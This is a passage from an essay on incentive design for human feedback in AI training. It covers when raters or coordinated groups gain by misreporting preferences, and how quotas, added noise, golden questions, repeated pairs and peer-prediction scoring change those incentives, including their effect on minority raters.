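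You can gain by lying only if the other two people split their votes between your second and third choices. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to you on average, while a vote for your second choice makes it win, worth b. So without direct consequences, you gain by lying if b is more than 1/3. If you also have to live with the option you vote for, and β is 1, lying loses you a − b, so you gain overall only if b − 1/3 is more than a − b.

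| Your utilities | Gain from lying | Cost when β is 1 | Worth lying when β is 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | No |
| 0.46, 0.44, 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 | Yes |

If every set of utilities is equally likely, a third of people could gain by lying in some situation when β is 0, but only a ninth could when β is 1. The same geometry gives a share of 1/(3 + 6β) for any β, or 1 in 63 when β is 10. The people who could still gain like their second choice almost as much as their first, and their lies misrepresent their preferences the least. These shares count people who could ever gain, not how often anyone would lie. A lie helps only when the other two voters split in the required way, which happens two times in nine if they vote at random.

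People also give up more by misreporting when they have to provide more demonstrations. In an earlier version of the work, Fickinger and colleagues let each person choose an action many times, count the most frequent choice as their vote, and then have the robot act once. To change their vote, a person has to choose something other than their favourite at least half the time. If the favourite is worth 1 and the runner-up 0.9, a person who does this over more than 20 rounds loses more than 1, which is more than the robot's single action could be worth. But if the robot goes on to act for them a thousand times, the benefit of misreporting is a thousand times larger, and offsetting it would take a thousand times as many demonstrations.

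### Where such data exist and what they leave out

Developers can find consequential choices in ordinary use of a system. A programmer who accepts a suggested change has to maintain the code, and a nurse who picks one of two draft letters has to sign that letter. In a music player, a listener loses nothing by giving a thumbs-up to a song they hate, as one of Cen and colleagues' participants discovered, but listening to the whole song takes three minutes. The condition on β is still hard to meet, because someone who expects to use a system for years may willingly accept a week of slightly worse choices to shape it.

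Fickinger and colleagues suggest that Tay would have turned out better if it had learned from people's work accounts, where racist messages have consequences. I doubt this is a good example of the method, because people can also get in trouble at work for some honest messages. An employee who dislikes a company policy would probably keep quiet about it. The method only works if people lose something by acting against their own preferences, rather than by revealing them.

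Choices like these also reveal only what someone likes best. Suppose two people value three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. Each demonstrates their favourite, which has a total value of 0.6 across both people, so the robot never learns that the middle option has a total value of 0.8. Fickinger and colleagues propose rewarding people only the first time they choose each action. Impatient people then choose actions in order from best to worst, which gives the robot their full ranking. The robot picks an action completely at random half the time, and otherwise favours actions that people chose early. In this example, it would pick the middle option only about 30 per cent of the time, because the rankings don't show how close its value is to that of each person's favourite.

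A developer also can't have people live with the results of every choice it needs to know about. For example, people shouldn't have to follow dangerous medical advice to prove that they dislike it. People's choices for themselves are also weak evidence of how they think a system should treat others. Someone who happily takes blunt advice may think a chatbot should be gentle with strangers.

### Rationing strong opinions

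Raters often mark how strongly they prefer a reply, and a rater who wants more influence can mark every preference as strong. A quota prevents this by letting raters mark only half their preferences as strong, for example, so a rater who exaggerates one preference has to understate another.

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, showed that quotas can almost completely overcome the incentive problem when people make many similar decisions. In their voting example, two people repeatedly choose between two options, which we can treat as two replies. Each person prefers one reply with a strength of 1 or 2, and all combinations of strength and direction are equally likely. The system picks the reply with the stronger total support and breaks ties with a coin toss.

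Without a quota, everyone would claim a strength of 2, and the system would amount to a simple vote. The quota requires each person to claim each strength half the time. The table shows what a claim achieves if the other person's reports match the expected frequencies.

| Claimed strength | Chance your reply wins | Gain over a coin toss if you care by 1 | Gain if you care by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
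| 2 | 87.5% | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 62.5% | 0.125 | 0.25 |

If you have one preference of each strength, honest claims gain you 0.125 + 0.75 = 0.875, while swapping them gains you 0.375 + 0.25 = 0.625. Honesty is better, so your claims show which choice you care about more. Each person gains 0.4375 per choice on average, compared with 0.375 under a simple vote.

Quotas can also produce the deal that Carla and Dan missed when they voted separately on each question. Carla wanted more detail and warmth, and Dan wanted less of both. Carla cared more about detail, and Dan about warmth. If each may mark one question as important and marks it honestly, Carla gets her way on detail and Dan on warmth, so both gain 1/2. If Dan marks detail instead, both questions end in a tie and he gains nothing.

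The general method works for any number of people and options. Each person reports their preferences on all the decisions at once, under a quota that makes them report each possible preference as often as it is expected to occur. The system then treats the reports as true. The decision rule it aims for must be one that no other rule could improve on for everyone on average. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that, as the number of decisions grows, everyone's average utility approaches what they would get if all reports were honest. A person can secure this utility by being as honest as the quota allows, whatever the others do, and the most that a group can gain by lying together shrinks to zero.

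### The lies a quota forces people to tell

Real preferences rarely match a quota exactly. If a rater labels 100 pairs and each preference has an even chance of being strong, the number of strong ones will typically differ from 50 by about four, so the rater will have to mislabel about four pairs to meet the quota. With 10,000 pairs, the rater will have to mislabel about 40, or 0.4 per cent. Jackson and Sonnenschein show more generally that the share of forced lies falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of decisions.

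Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) originally claimed that people would tell no more lies than the quota required. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"*, corrected this with an example in which someone prefers to lie twice. Suppose a rater has to ask for a formal, a friendly and a blunt reply once each over three prompts, but wants formal, formal and friendly. One lie would meet the quota, but if the rater minds a blunt reply least on the third prompt, they may prefer to ask for formal, friendly and blunt, which takes two lies.

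| Report | Value on prompt 1 | Value on prompt 2 | Value on prompt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, blunt, friendly (one lie) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Formal, friendly, blunt (two lies) | 10 | 6 | 7 | 23 |

The rater would hate a blunt reply to the second prompt but wouldn't much mind one to the third. So they ask for a friendly reply to the second, and the quota then forces them to lie about the third as well. Ball and colleagues prove that with k possible preferences, the number of lies is at most k − 1 times the necessary minimum. With three possible preferences, the limit is twice the minimum, so the share of lies still shrinks to zero.

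### Why quotas are harder to use with raters

Quotas work only if raters can't predict where their strong marks will matter. A rater who knows that everyone prefers the same reply to a prompt would waste a strong mark by using it there, and would do better to save it for a prompt on which people disagree, even one the rater cares less about. Raters can often guess which prompts are contested, so strong marks would tend to collect on those prompts and exaggerate how much people care about their topics.

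The developer also has to know in advance how often a typical person has a strong preference. A quota of 50 strong marks per 100 pairs understates the views of a rater who cares a lot about 80 of the pairs and overstates those of one who cares a lot about 20. That may be acceptable if the aim is to give everyone equal influence, but the marks then show only which pairs each rater cares about more than their others.

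A bigger obstacle is that Jackson and Sonnenschein assume people's preferences are independent. To stop groups from coordinating, their mechanism checks whether some people's reports follow others' more closely than chance would allow, and if so replaces those reports with random ones. Honest raters would constantly fail this test because they often agree that one reply is better. A developer could keep the quota and drop the test, but would then lose the proof that groups can't gain by coordinating.

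### Adding noise to limit each person's influence

A developer can also directly limit the benefit of lying by making the outcome depend very little on any one person's report. Differential privacy, which researchers developed to protect people's data, can encourage honesty in this way. *Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions* (Roth, 2014) describes it as limiting the harm people can suffer from having their data used in a computation. A mechanism satisfies differential privacy at level ε if changing one person's report multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. When ε is 0.01, the probability changes by at most about 1 per cent.

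McSherry and Talwar, in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, pointed out that such a mechanism must also be approximately strategyproof. Suppose the outcome's value to you lies between 0 and 1. A lie can multiply the probability of every outcome you like by at most e^ε, so it can multiply your expected utility by at most the same factor. Since your expected utility can't exceed 1,

gain from lying ≤ e^ε − 1

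For small ε, this bound is almost exactly ε, so with ε at 0.01 nobody can gain more than about 0.01 by misreporting. The guarantee doesn't require payments, single-peaked preferences or features that fill a box.

The drawback is that the mechanism will sometimes choose an unpopular outcome. A standard way to achieve differential privacy is to choose each option with a probability proportional to exp(ε × votes / 2). If half the raters want one reply, 30 per cent want a second and 20 per cent want a third, the first is the most likely to be chosen, but either of the others could be.

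| Raters | ε | Most one rater can gain | Chance that the most popular reply wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.105 | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.010 | over 99.9% |

With more raters, the same protection reduces accuracy much less. But the protection weakens quickly against groups, because each extra member can multiply the probabilities again. With ε at 0.01, ten people who lie together could each gain up to 0.105, and for groups of 70 or more the formula gives no useful limit.

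The guarantee must also cover everything a person submits. If a developer protects each comparison separately at an ε of 0.01, the effective ε for a rater who makes 200 comparisons is 2. The formula then gives an upper limit of 6.4 on the rater's gain, which guarantees nothing because the most anyone could gain on this scale is 1.

Chatbots already choose their replies partly at random, which can provide some of the same protection. In the standard form of RLHF, the trained model multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(β × r), where β is again the strength of training. Suppose r is the average of n raters' separate scores, with each score between 0 and 1. One rater can then change r by at most 1/n, and so change any reply's probability by at most a factor of exp(2β/n). With β at 10 and 1,000 raters, the most a rater could gain by lying is about 0.02. With 20 raters, the factor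 is 2.7, which gives no protection. Ordinary pooled training doesn't limit scores this way, so a single rater may have much more influence on prompts that few others have seen.

However, noise gives people very little reason to be honest. If no report can change your expected utility by much, an honest report, a lie and a random click are all about equally good for you. If comparing two replies takes three minutes of reading, a rater gains far more from skipping the reading and clicking at random than they could lose through that click's effect on the model.

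### Relying on large numbers

In a big enough group, each person has little influence even without added noise. Building on this, Azevedo and Budish (2019), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, call a mechanism strategyproof in the large if the most a person can expect to gain by lying shrinks to zero as the number of participants grows. This standard is weaker than ordinary strategyproofness, which assumes nothing about the others' reports, because they assume those reports are independent draws from a distribution in which every possible report has some chance of appearing.

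The standard separates lies that stop being worthwhile in large groups from lies that benefit the liar in groups of any size. If the winners of an auction pay what they bid, bidding less than your true value saves you money however many people take part. If all winners pay the same market price, one bid among thousands barely affects it, so you gain almost nothing by lying. Paying raters a bonus for agreeing with the majority creates the same problem as the first auction, because someone who privately prefers the unpopular reply gains as much by lying in a pool of 10,000 as in a pool of ten.

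A rater who cares only about how the model behaves gains little by lying when there are a million reports, because one report hardly affects the shared outcome. This holds for almost any reasonable way of combining reports, including the mean and the Borda count. But such a rater also gains little by being honest, so a slight dislike of lying would be enough to keep them honest, and a slight dislike of reading would be enough to make them click at random. Klockmann and colleagues found that people chose more selfishly when they shared the training with others, which suggests that a large pool of raters may weaken the dislike of lying.

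### Organised groups in a large pool

A larger pool makes it harder for one person to change the result by lying, but a group that lies together doesn't have to grow as fast as the pool to keep its influence. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz, 2012) shows this for a broad class of voting rules, under some conditions on how people vote. In an election with n voters, a group's chance of being able to change the result to its advantage rises smoothly with its size, from almost zero when the group is much smaller than √n to almost one when it is much larger.

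The square root appears because chance alone produces a lead of roughly the square root of the number of voters. If 10,000 people each vote for one of two replies by tossing a coin, the winning margin is typically around 100 votes, so a group of a few hundred can usually overturn it.

| Size of pool | √n | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

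So in close contests, swaying a larger pool takes more people but a smaller share of the pool. Where one reply has a clear lead, the number of people needed grows in proportion to the pool. In the earlier Borda example with 5,000 raters, 501 people could overturn a lead of 1,000 points. With 50,000 raters and a proportionally larger lead, it would take about ten times as many. Disputed political questions are more likely to be close, and people are also most likely to organise around them.

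Azevedo and Budish's assumption that people report independently also fails for members of a group and for people who have all read the same post telling them how to vote.

### Questions that few raters see

Even in a large pool, a single rater can have a lot of influence over some answers, because no rater sees every prompt. If 1,000 raters label 100 pairs each, spread evenly over 50,000 prompts, each prompt gets only two labels. The reward model also learns from similar prompts, so a rater's influence depends on how many others have labelled prompts like theirs. If five nurses label all the prompts about drug doses, each has about a fifth of the influence over those answers.

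Developers can reduce this problem by counting the raters on each topic and recruiting more where there are few. They can also assign prompts at random. Suppose 100 of 10,000 raters belong to an organised group, and each prompt goes to five randomly chosen raters. The group will have a majority on only about one prompt in 100,000. If raters can choose their own topics, all 100 could choose drug doses and outnumber the other raters on that topic.

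### How often a lie would pay

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't establish how often someone could gain by lying. If profitable lies were extremely rare, a developer could ignore them. When three people vote for one of three options and ties go to the option that comes first in the alphabet, someone could gain by lying in 36 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or one in six. If you pick a combination, a person and a false ballot at random, the lie helps that person about 3 per cent of the time.

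Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, proved that no reasonable rule makes profitable lies vanishingly rare when there are three options and every ranking is equally likely. Let s be the smallest share of situations in which you would have to change a rule's outcome to turn it into a dictatorship or a rule with only two possible winners. Then a random lie by a random voter succeeds with a probability of at least

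C × s⁶ / n

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule or on n, the number of voters. If the rule treats all the options alike, s² replaces s⁶, with a different constant. The constant is extremely small in the general case but reasonable for rules that treat the options alike.

Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, extended the result to any number of options, k, without requiring the rule to treat them alike. This matters to developers, who often refuse to let some replies win however people vote. Mossel and Rácz give the similar example of a search engine in child-safe mode. They measure s from the rules that nobody can manipulate, and prove that someone can gain by lying in at least this share of situations:

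s¹⁵ / (10³⁹ × n⁶⁷ × k¹⁶⁶)

With 100 voters, three options and an s of 0.1, the bound is about 10⁻²⁶⁷. They didn't try to make it tight. It shows that the share can't fall exponentially as voters or options are added, but a developer can't use it to estimate how often 100 raters could gain by lying.

The true figure can be much higher. Friedgut and colleagues note that when the option with the most first-choice votes wins, any one of n voters can gain by lying in a share of situations on the order of 1/√n. Ignoring the constant factor, that is about 10 per cent with 100 voters and 1 per cent with 10,000.

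All these results assume that people's rankings are completely random. No such theorem could hold for every pattern of preferences, because nobody has a reason to lie if, for example, everyone agrees on the best reply. Raters often do agree, so close contests are probably rarer in practice than in the theorems. But a vote in an election matters only if it changes the winner, while in RLHF with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, even a slight exaggeration shifts the probabilities a little. Lies that benefit the liar may therefore be much more common in RLHF than in elections, though the benefit would usually be very small.

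### How hard a good lie is to find

Even if useful lies are common, people might not be able to work them out. In *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) found a voting rule for which calculating the winner is easy but finding a useful lie is NP-complete, even for someone who knows how everyone else will vote. Nobody knows a method that solves every large case of an NP-complete problem quickly. Bartholdi and colleagues also found that many standard voting rules lack this protection. Bartholdi and James Orlin later showed that the single transferable vote is also hard to manipulate in this sense. With one winner, the single transferable vote is the instant runoff described earlier.

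The difficulty appears only when there are many options. A rater who ranks four replies has 24 possible rankings and can try them all. Ten replies have about 3.6 million rankings, which a computer can check quickly if it can calculate the winner for each one. Coordinating a group's ballots can be hard even with just a few options, but groups have other advantages over a single rater.

NP-completeness also describes the hardest cases, which a liar may never face. Walsh (2010), in *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?*, tested how hard the calculation is in practice and became more doubtful that complexity offers any real protection. *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (2010) reports experiments with groups whose members all cast the same ballot. A group of about √n people could make a randomly chosen candidate win about half the time,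 and the larger the group, the less computing it took to find a ballot that worked or prove that none existed. The calculation was hardest for groups smaller than √n, which usually couldn't have succeeded anyway.

A voter may be able to find a profitable lie by guessing at random. Friedgut and colleagues describe a result by Marcus Isaksson, Guy Kindler and Elchanan Mossel in which a voter randomly shuffles four neighbouring options in their ranking. For rules that treat the options alike and are far from a dictatorship, the chance that the shuffle helps the voter is at least an inverse polynomial in the numbers of voters and options. A computer that can test the outcome of each ballot could therefore succeed by repeated guessing in a reasonable share of cases, at least in theory. Mossel and Rácz removed the requirement that the rule treat the options alike. The difficulty of computing a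 profitable lie could still protect a mechanism if real preferences are far from random, or if only a few voters can find such lies easily.

For systems that learn from demonstrations, Fickinger and colleagues' fast solver is already a reason not to rely on a useful lie being hard to compute. A lack of information is probably a more serious obstacle, because all these calculations start from other people's reports. Holliday and colleagues found that limited information protects some rules, such as instant runoff, fairly well. A developer who wants to keep this protection should avoid showing raters how others have answered. Public leaderboards can't hide this information completely, because their rankings show which models are close rivals.

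## Paying raters who have no stake in the result

Most contract raters have no reason to distort a model's behaviour, so the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which concerns people who care about a shared outcome, is not an obstacle. But they also have no reason to read the replies before choosing one, and charging them for their influence on the outcome wouldn't give them a reason to read.

The developer therefore has to pay raters more for careful, honest answers than for careless ones. It can set each rater's pay separately, but it has to decide what to base that pay on, and often nobody knows which reply is right.

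### When the developer already knows some answers

A test question, or golden question, is a comparison whose right answer the developer knows, mixed in with the ordinary ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that the right answer should be clear-cut and that test questions should look like all the others. If careful people split evenly on a question, a wrong answer doesn't show that a rater was careless, and if raters can spot the test questions, they can be careful only on those. The researchers suggest running a reward model over the unlabelled pairs, keeping the ones it is most confident about and having experts check them. On most of the six datasets they tried, the reward model matched the human label more than 90 per cent of the time for the tenth of pairs it was most confident about.

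They also ran an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific, a site for recruiting study participants. Some test questions were disguised as ordinary pairs, while others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who got all their test questions right were more accurate on the remaining pairs than those who missed one, and the gap was larger with the disguised questions. So disguised questions are better at picking out careful raters, though the gap could arise without any rater becoming more careful. Test questions with clear right answers also can't show whether someone is honest about pairs where people disagree.

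The developer then has to turn test results into pay. Suppose a rater compares 1,000 pairs, of which 50 are test questions. Raters who read a test question get it right 96 per cent of the time, and those who click at random get it right half the time. If the developer pays a bonus for at least 40 right answers, a rater who reads only 80 per cent of the pairs still gets the bonus 94 per cent of the time. More test questions don't solve this. With 500 test questions and a pass mark of 400, luck matters less, so a rater can read 71 per cent of the pairs and have about the same chance of getting the bonus.

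Alternatively, the developer can pay in proportion to right answers. In the earlier example, a rater earned 50 cents per comparison, and reading took three minutes while a random click took 15 seconds. Suppose the developer instead pays $40 for the batch, adds $20 for each correct test answer above 25, and subtracts $20 for each one short of 25.

| | Reads every pair | Clicks at random |
|---|---|---|
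| Time taken | 50 hours | about 4 hours |
| Test answers right, on average | 48 | 25 |
| Average pay | $500 | $40 |
| Average pay per hour | $10 | just under $10 |

The careful rater earns the same as before, while the random clicker's pay falls from $120 an hour to just under $10. But this works only if the developer can carry a negative balance over to the next batch. If pay can't fall below zero, the random clicker earns about $13 an hour.

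*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares both contracts with an ideal one, under which the developer can see exactly how careful each rater is. Raters in the model dislike risk, so the developer has to compensate them for bad luck in the checks. With n checks, the developer's shortfall from the ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with a bonus and 1/n with proportional pay, which is the fastest rate any contract can achieve. Quadrupling the number of checks therefore cuts the shortfall to a quarter with proportional pay, but only to slightly less than half with a bonus.

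Raters can reduce their effort gradually, so they end up just above whatever pass mark the developer sets for a bonus. Earlier theory favoured bonuses because it assumed that people choose between a few fixed levels of effort, which would let the developer set the mark between two of them.

### Checking raters against experts or against themselves

Many preference questions have no certain answer, so developers often check a rater's work by having an expert relabel some of the pairs. When opinions differ, this does little to distinguish careful raters from people clicking at random. If 70 per cent of people prefer one reply, and the expert is as likely to prefer it as anyone else, a careful rater agrees with the expert 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Someone clicking at random agrees 50 per cent of the time. To pass at least 80 per cent of careful raters and no more than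 5 per cent of random clickers, the developer would need about 240 checks per rater.

*How Humans Help LLMs* reports similar numbers for real data. On three of four preference datasets, even the best possible test would need 100 to 500 checked labels to assess one rater reasonably well. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, an expert would have to check 10% to 50% of a week's work, so the developer might as well hire the expert to do the labelling.

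The paper's alternative is to show raters some pairs twice and see whether they give the same answer. In the kidney-allocation data described earlier, people changed 6.9 per cent of their answers when they saw a question again. If careful raters are about as consistent, they will match their earlier answer 93 per cent of the time, while raters who click at random will do so 50 per cent of the time. Eight repeated pairs would then be enough to meet the same standard.

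However, this assumes that careless raters choose at random. Someone who always picks the longer reply without reading either, or who lies the same way each time, will be perfectly consistent. Repeated questions help catch random clicking, but a developer who pays for consistency alone gives raters a reason to follow a simple rule.

Test questions and repeated questions don't suit ordinary users, who write their own prompts and have no obligation to answer twice. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) propose showing users replies from two models, one stronger than the other. If attentive people prefer the stronger model's reply 70 per cent of the time, a user who picks it about half the time is probably clicking at random. The developer can then discard that user's labels, but it has to know how often attentive people prefer the stronger model. A user who picks it 60 per cent of the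 time could be fully attentive if the true rate is 60 per cent, or attentive only a fifth of the time if the true rate is 100 per cent.

### When the answer comes out later

Some questions have answers that nobody knows when the rater responds but that the developer can check afterwards. Hao and Duan give the example of a navigation app that asks drivers whether a road is congested and later receives data from sensors in the pavement. Each worker reports a probability, and the app averages the reports using a weight for each worker. After every round, it updates the weights:

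new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

The error is the gap between the reported probability and the truth, which is 1 if the road was congested and 0 if it wasn't. The parameter α sets how quickly inaccurate workers lose weight. In the model, workers want as much weight as possible because it brings influence or pay.

If you are scored by squared error, you do best on average by reporting the probability you believe. If you think there is a 60 per cent chance of congestion, reporting 60 per cent gives an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Reporting 80 per cent raises it to 0.28, and reporting 100 per cent raises it to 0.40.

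Other reasonable-looking rules reward exaggeration. Hao and Duan describe one that gives a worker a weight of 1 for a report within 0.2 of the truth, 0.5 for a report within 0.5, and nothing otherwise. A worker with a belief of 60 per cent would expect a weight of 0.3 from reporting it honestly and 0.6 from reporting 80 per cent. Hedge, a standard learning method, multiplies each weight by exp(−η × squared error), where η is the learning rate. When η is 1, the same worker would do best by reporting about 68 per cent. Another common method estimates the truth from the workers' reports, which rewards workers for siding with the majority.

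Hao and Duan judge their mechanism by its regret, which here means the platform's total squared error minus that of the most accurate worker, identified in hindsight. (Regret in the earlier gaming test meant what a respondent could gain by lying.) With N workers and T rounds, and a suitable α, the regret is at most

3 × √(T × ln N / 2)

The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but this may take a long time. With 50 workers, the bound is 0.19 per round after 500 rounds and 0.019 after 50,000. Someone who answered "50 per cent" to everything would have an average squared error of only 0.25, so a guarantee of 0.19 is weak. With weekly updates, 500 rounds would take nearly ten years. The method did better than its guarantee in a simulation with five workers, where the most accurate one had over 90 per cent of the total weight by round 500. When the platform could hear from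 only one worker per round, it took about 2,500 rounds to give the best worker nearly 80 per cent of the weight.

The median works well for combining preferences along a line, but it fails here even when everyone is honest. Suppose one worker is always right and four always report 50 per cent. The median is 50 per cent in every round, so the platform's squared error stays at 0.25 while the best worker's is zero, and total regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. This happens because the median doesn't give more weight to a worker whose extreme reports have proved reliable.

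The later check doesn't have to be perfect. If it gives the wrong answer with probability ε, a worker's best report differs from their true belief by at most ε, and the average regret rises by at most 2ε. For example, if a sensor is wrong 5 per cent of the time, someone who is 90 per cent sure of congestion would report 86 per cent.

The proof that workers report honestly is based on a worker's expected weight, but their influence depends on their share of the total weight. Hao and Duan acknowledge that truthfulness is hard to guarantee when utility depends on the weights in more complicated ways. More importantly, no sensor can establish which of two condolence messages is kinder, so their method suits factual feedback much better than the value judgments developers often want.

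### When nobody will ever know the answer

Peer prediction pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's answers. The simplest version, output agreement, pays you whenever you match a randomly chosen peer. Suppose you and a peer compare the same pairs of replies, and reply A is always the more cautious one. Each of you honestly prefers A in 60 per cent of the pairs, and your honest preferences agree in 70 per cent. If your peer is honest, you will match them 70 per cent of the time by answering honestly but only 60 per cent by always answering A. But if you both always answer A, you will match every time without reading anything.

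Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh found a remedy in 2013, which later researchers generalised as correlated agreement. It pays a rater for agreeing with a peer on a pair they both judged, but subtracts for agreement between the rater's answer on one pair and the peer's answer on an unrelated pair. Two honest raters would agree on unrelated pairs 52 per cent of the time by chance (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

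| Behaviour | Agreement on shared pairs | Agreement on unrelated pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 70% | 52% | 0.18 |
| You always answer A, your peer is honest | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| You both always answer A | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| You click at random, your peer is honest | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Subtracting chance agreement also protects people with less common opinions. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) states that output agreement is truthful only if your own opinion is always the one your peer is most likely to hold. With two possible answers, correlated agreement needs only that holding an opinion makes it more likely that your peer holds it too.

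Suppose raters pick A 80 per cent of the time and agree on 76 per cent of shared pairs. If you prefer B on some pair, your peer has a 40 per cent chance of preferring it too. Output agreement would reward you for saying A, which matches your peer's answer 60 per cent of the time. Under correlated agreement, saying B earns 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 on average, while saying A earns 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20, because your preference for B is a sign that B is more popular on this pair than usual.

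Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, uses the same idea but needs only one question. Each person gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. The score rewards accurate predictions, and it also rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

score for an answer = log(actual share / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. Suppose 40 per cent of people prefer B. Those who do predict that 40 per cent will pick it, while the others predict 15 per cent. The average prediction is then about 22 per cent, so B scores 0.59. A, which is less common than predicted, scores −0.21. People who hold an opinion usually expect it to be more common than other people do, so each person should expect their own honest answer to be the surprisingly common one.

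Prelec's method depends on many people answering the same question, although later researchers developed versions for small groups. The method therefore suits a survey about an assistant's principles better than ordinary preference data, where often only one or two raters see each pair. It also takes raters longer, since they have to predict other people's answers as well as give their own.

All these methods depend on a link between what one person thinks and what others think. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper about using AI agents for economic theory, describes a scheme for eliciting honest grades that failed because it lacked such a link. The scheme scored graders on a quantity that was independent of their own impressions, so it couldn't reward them for reporting those impressions.

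### Slight preferences and pairwise feedback

The examples so far assume that a rater either prefers A or B, but real preferences vary in strength. A rater with a weak preference can earn more by misreporting it, even under correlated agreement. In the earlier example, raters pick A 60 per cent of the time. If you prefer A only slightly, you might think there is a 45 per cent chance that your peer prefers B. Saying A would then earn you 0.55 − 0.60 = −0.05, and saying B would earn you 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05, so you would say B. If enough people do this, the share who pick A will fall, and the point at which people switch will move again.

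*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) finds that incentives change substantially when people's opinions are finer-grained than the answers they can give. It suggests collecting finer answers, such as low, medium and high, scoring those, and then reducing them to two categories. Developers could try this fairly easily, since raters often already mark how strongly they prefer a reply.

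Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, work on pairwise feedback specifically. Their model lets raters choose both how hard to work and whether to be truthful, and they propose three properties that a payment scheme should have:

- **Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility.** The name suggests that raters shouldn't be able to settle into answering without reading.
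- **ω-Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility.** In the usual sense of these terms, honesty should be a rater's best response when the others are honest, presumably to within a margin ω.
- **Effort Competitiveness.** Working hard should presumably pay at least as well as cutting corners.

They propose a mechanism called Acyclic Peer Agreement but say only that they hope to prove it has all three properties. Even if they succeed, the second property is much weaker than strategyproofness.

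### When raters care about more than their average score

Peer prediction usually gives honest raters the highest expected score, but that guarantees honesty is in a rater's interest only if their utility is linear in their score. Zhang and colleagues point out that it often isn't. For example, a rater might get a bonus for scoring above some threshold, or lose the job for scoring below one.

Suppose a developer uses correlated agreement to score the raters who agree on 70 per cent of pairs, but scores them on just two pairs. An honest rater scores 1 with probability 22.5 per cent, −1 with probability 4.5 per cent, and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.18. A rater who answers A every time always scores 0. If a negative score means dismissal, always answering A without reading is the safe choice.

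One remedy is to turn the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize. A score of −1 gives no chance, 0 gives 50 per cent and 1 gives 100 per cent. An honest rater then wins 59 per cent of the time, and one who always answers A wins 50 per cent. Anyone who wants the prize does best by being honest, however they feel about risk. But a single draw makes pay depend heavily on luck, so Zhang and colleagues split the questions into groups and hold a separate draw for each.

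They also propose a method called enforced agreement, which fixes in advance how many times each answer will count. Suppose a rater labels 100 pairs, and the developer requires 50 of each answer. If the rater picks A 60 times, the developer randomly changes ten of those to B for scoring, then pays for matches with a peer. An honest rater matches 65 times on average. Someone who always answers A has 50 answers changed and matches only 50 times on average. With two possible answers, honesty is best for anyone who prefers a higher score, as long as holding an opinion makes it more likely that a peer shares it. With three or more, honesty is guaranteed only to give the highest average score.

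In Zhang and colleagues' simulations based on real labels, enforced agreement with a threshold bonus got raters to work equally hard for less money than any proportional payment they tested. This seems to contradict the finding in *How Humans Help LLMs* that proportional pay beats bonuses, but Zhang and colleagues assume that raters don't mind risk and that pay can't be negative, which makes proportional payments expensive. The better contract probably depends on how much raters dislike uncertain pay.

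### What happens to a sincere minority

Correlated agreement protects a minority opinion that any rater might hold on a given pair, but not a group of raters who regularly disagree with everyone else. Suppose 90 per cent of raters come from one culture and 10 per cent from another. Two raters from the same culture agree on 75 per cent of pairs, and two from different cultures agree on 40 per cent. Everyone picks A half the time, so chance agreement is 50 per cent. The table shows what a rater from the smaller group earns when the developer matches them with a random peer.

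| What the minority rater does | Agreement with a random peer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answers honestly | 43.5% | −0.065 |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 0 |
| Answers as someone from the majority would | 71.5% | 0.215 |

An honest minority rater earns less than a random clicker. They would do best by imitating the majority, which would make people look more alike in the data than they are. If the developer dismisses low scorers, the minority may disappear from the data altogether.

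Matching people with peers from their own culture would raise the honest score to 0.25. But the developer would have to know each person's group without relying on what they claim, since some raters already lie about their background to get better-paid work. The developer could also learn from past data that two groups tend to disagree and reward disagreement between them. Zhang and colleagues cite an extension of correlated agreement for raters of different kinds. But someone whose opinions are unrelated to anyone else's would still earn nothing for honesty.

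Other quality checks can make the same mistake. Cai and Li's main analysis assumes that attentive users all prefer the stronger model at the same rate, so their method would make a user who sincerely prefers the weaker model's plain style look inattentive. Test questions are safer if they cover only points where the minority also agrees. Showing raters the same pair twice is the fairest check, because it compares each rater's answers only with their own.

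### Raters who coordinate

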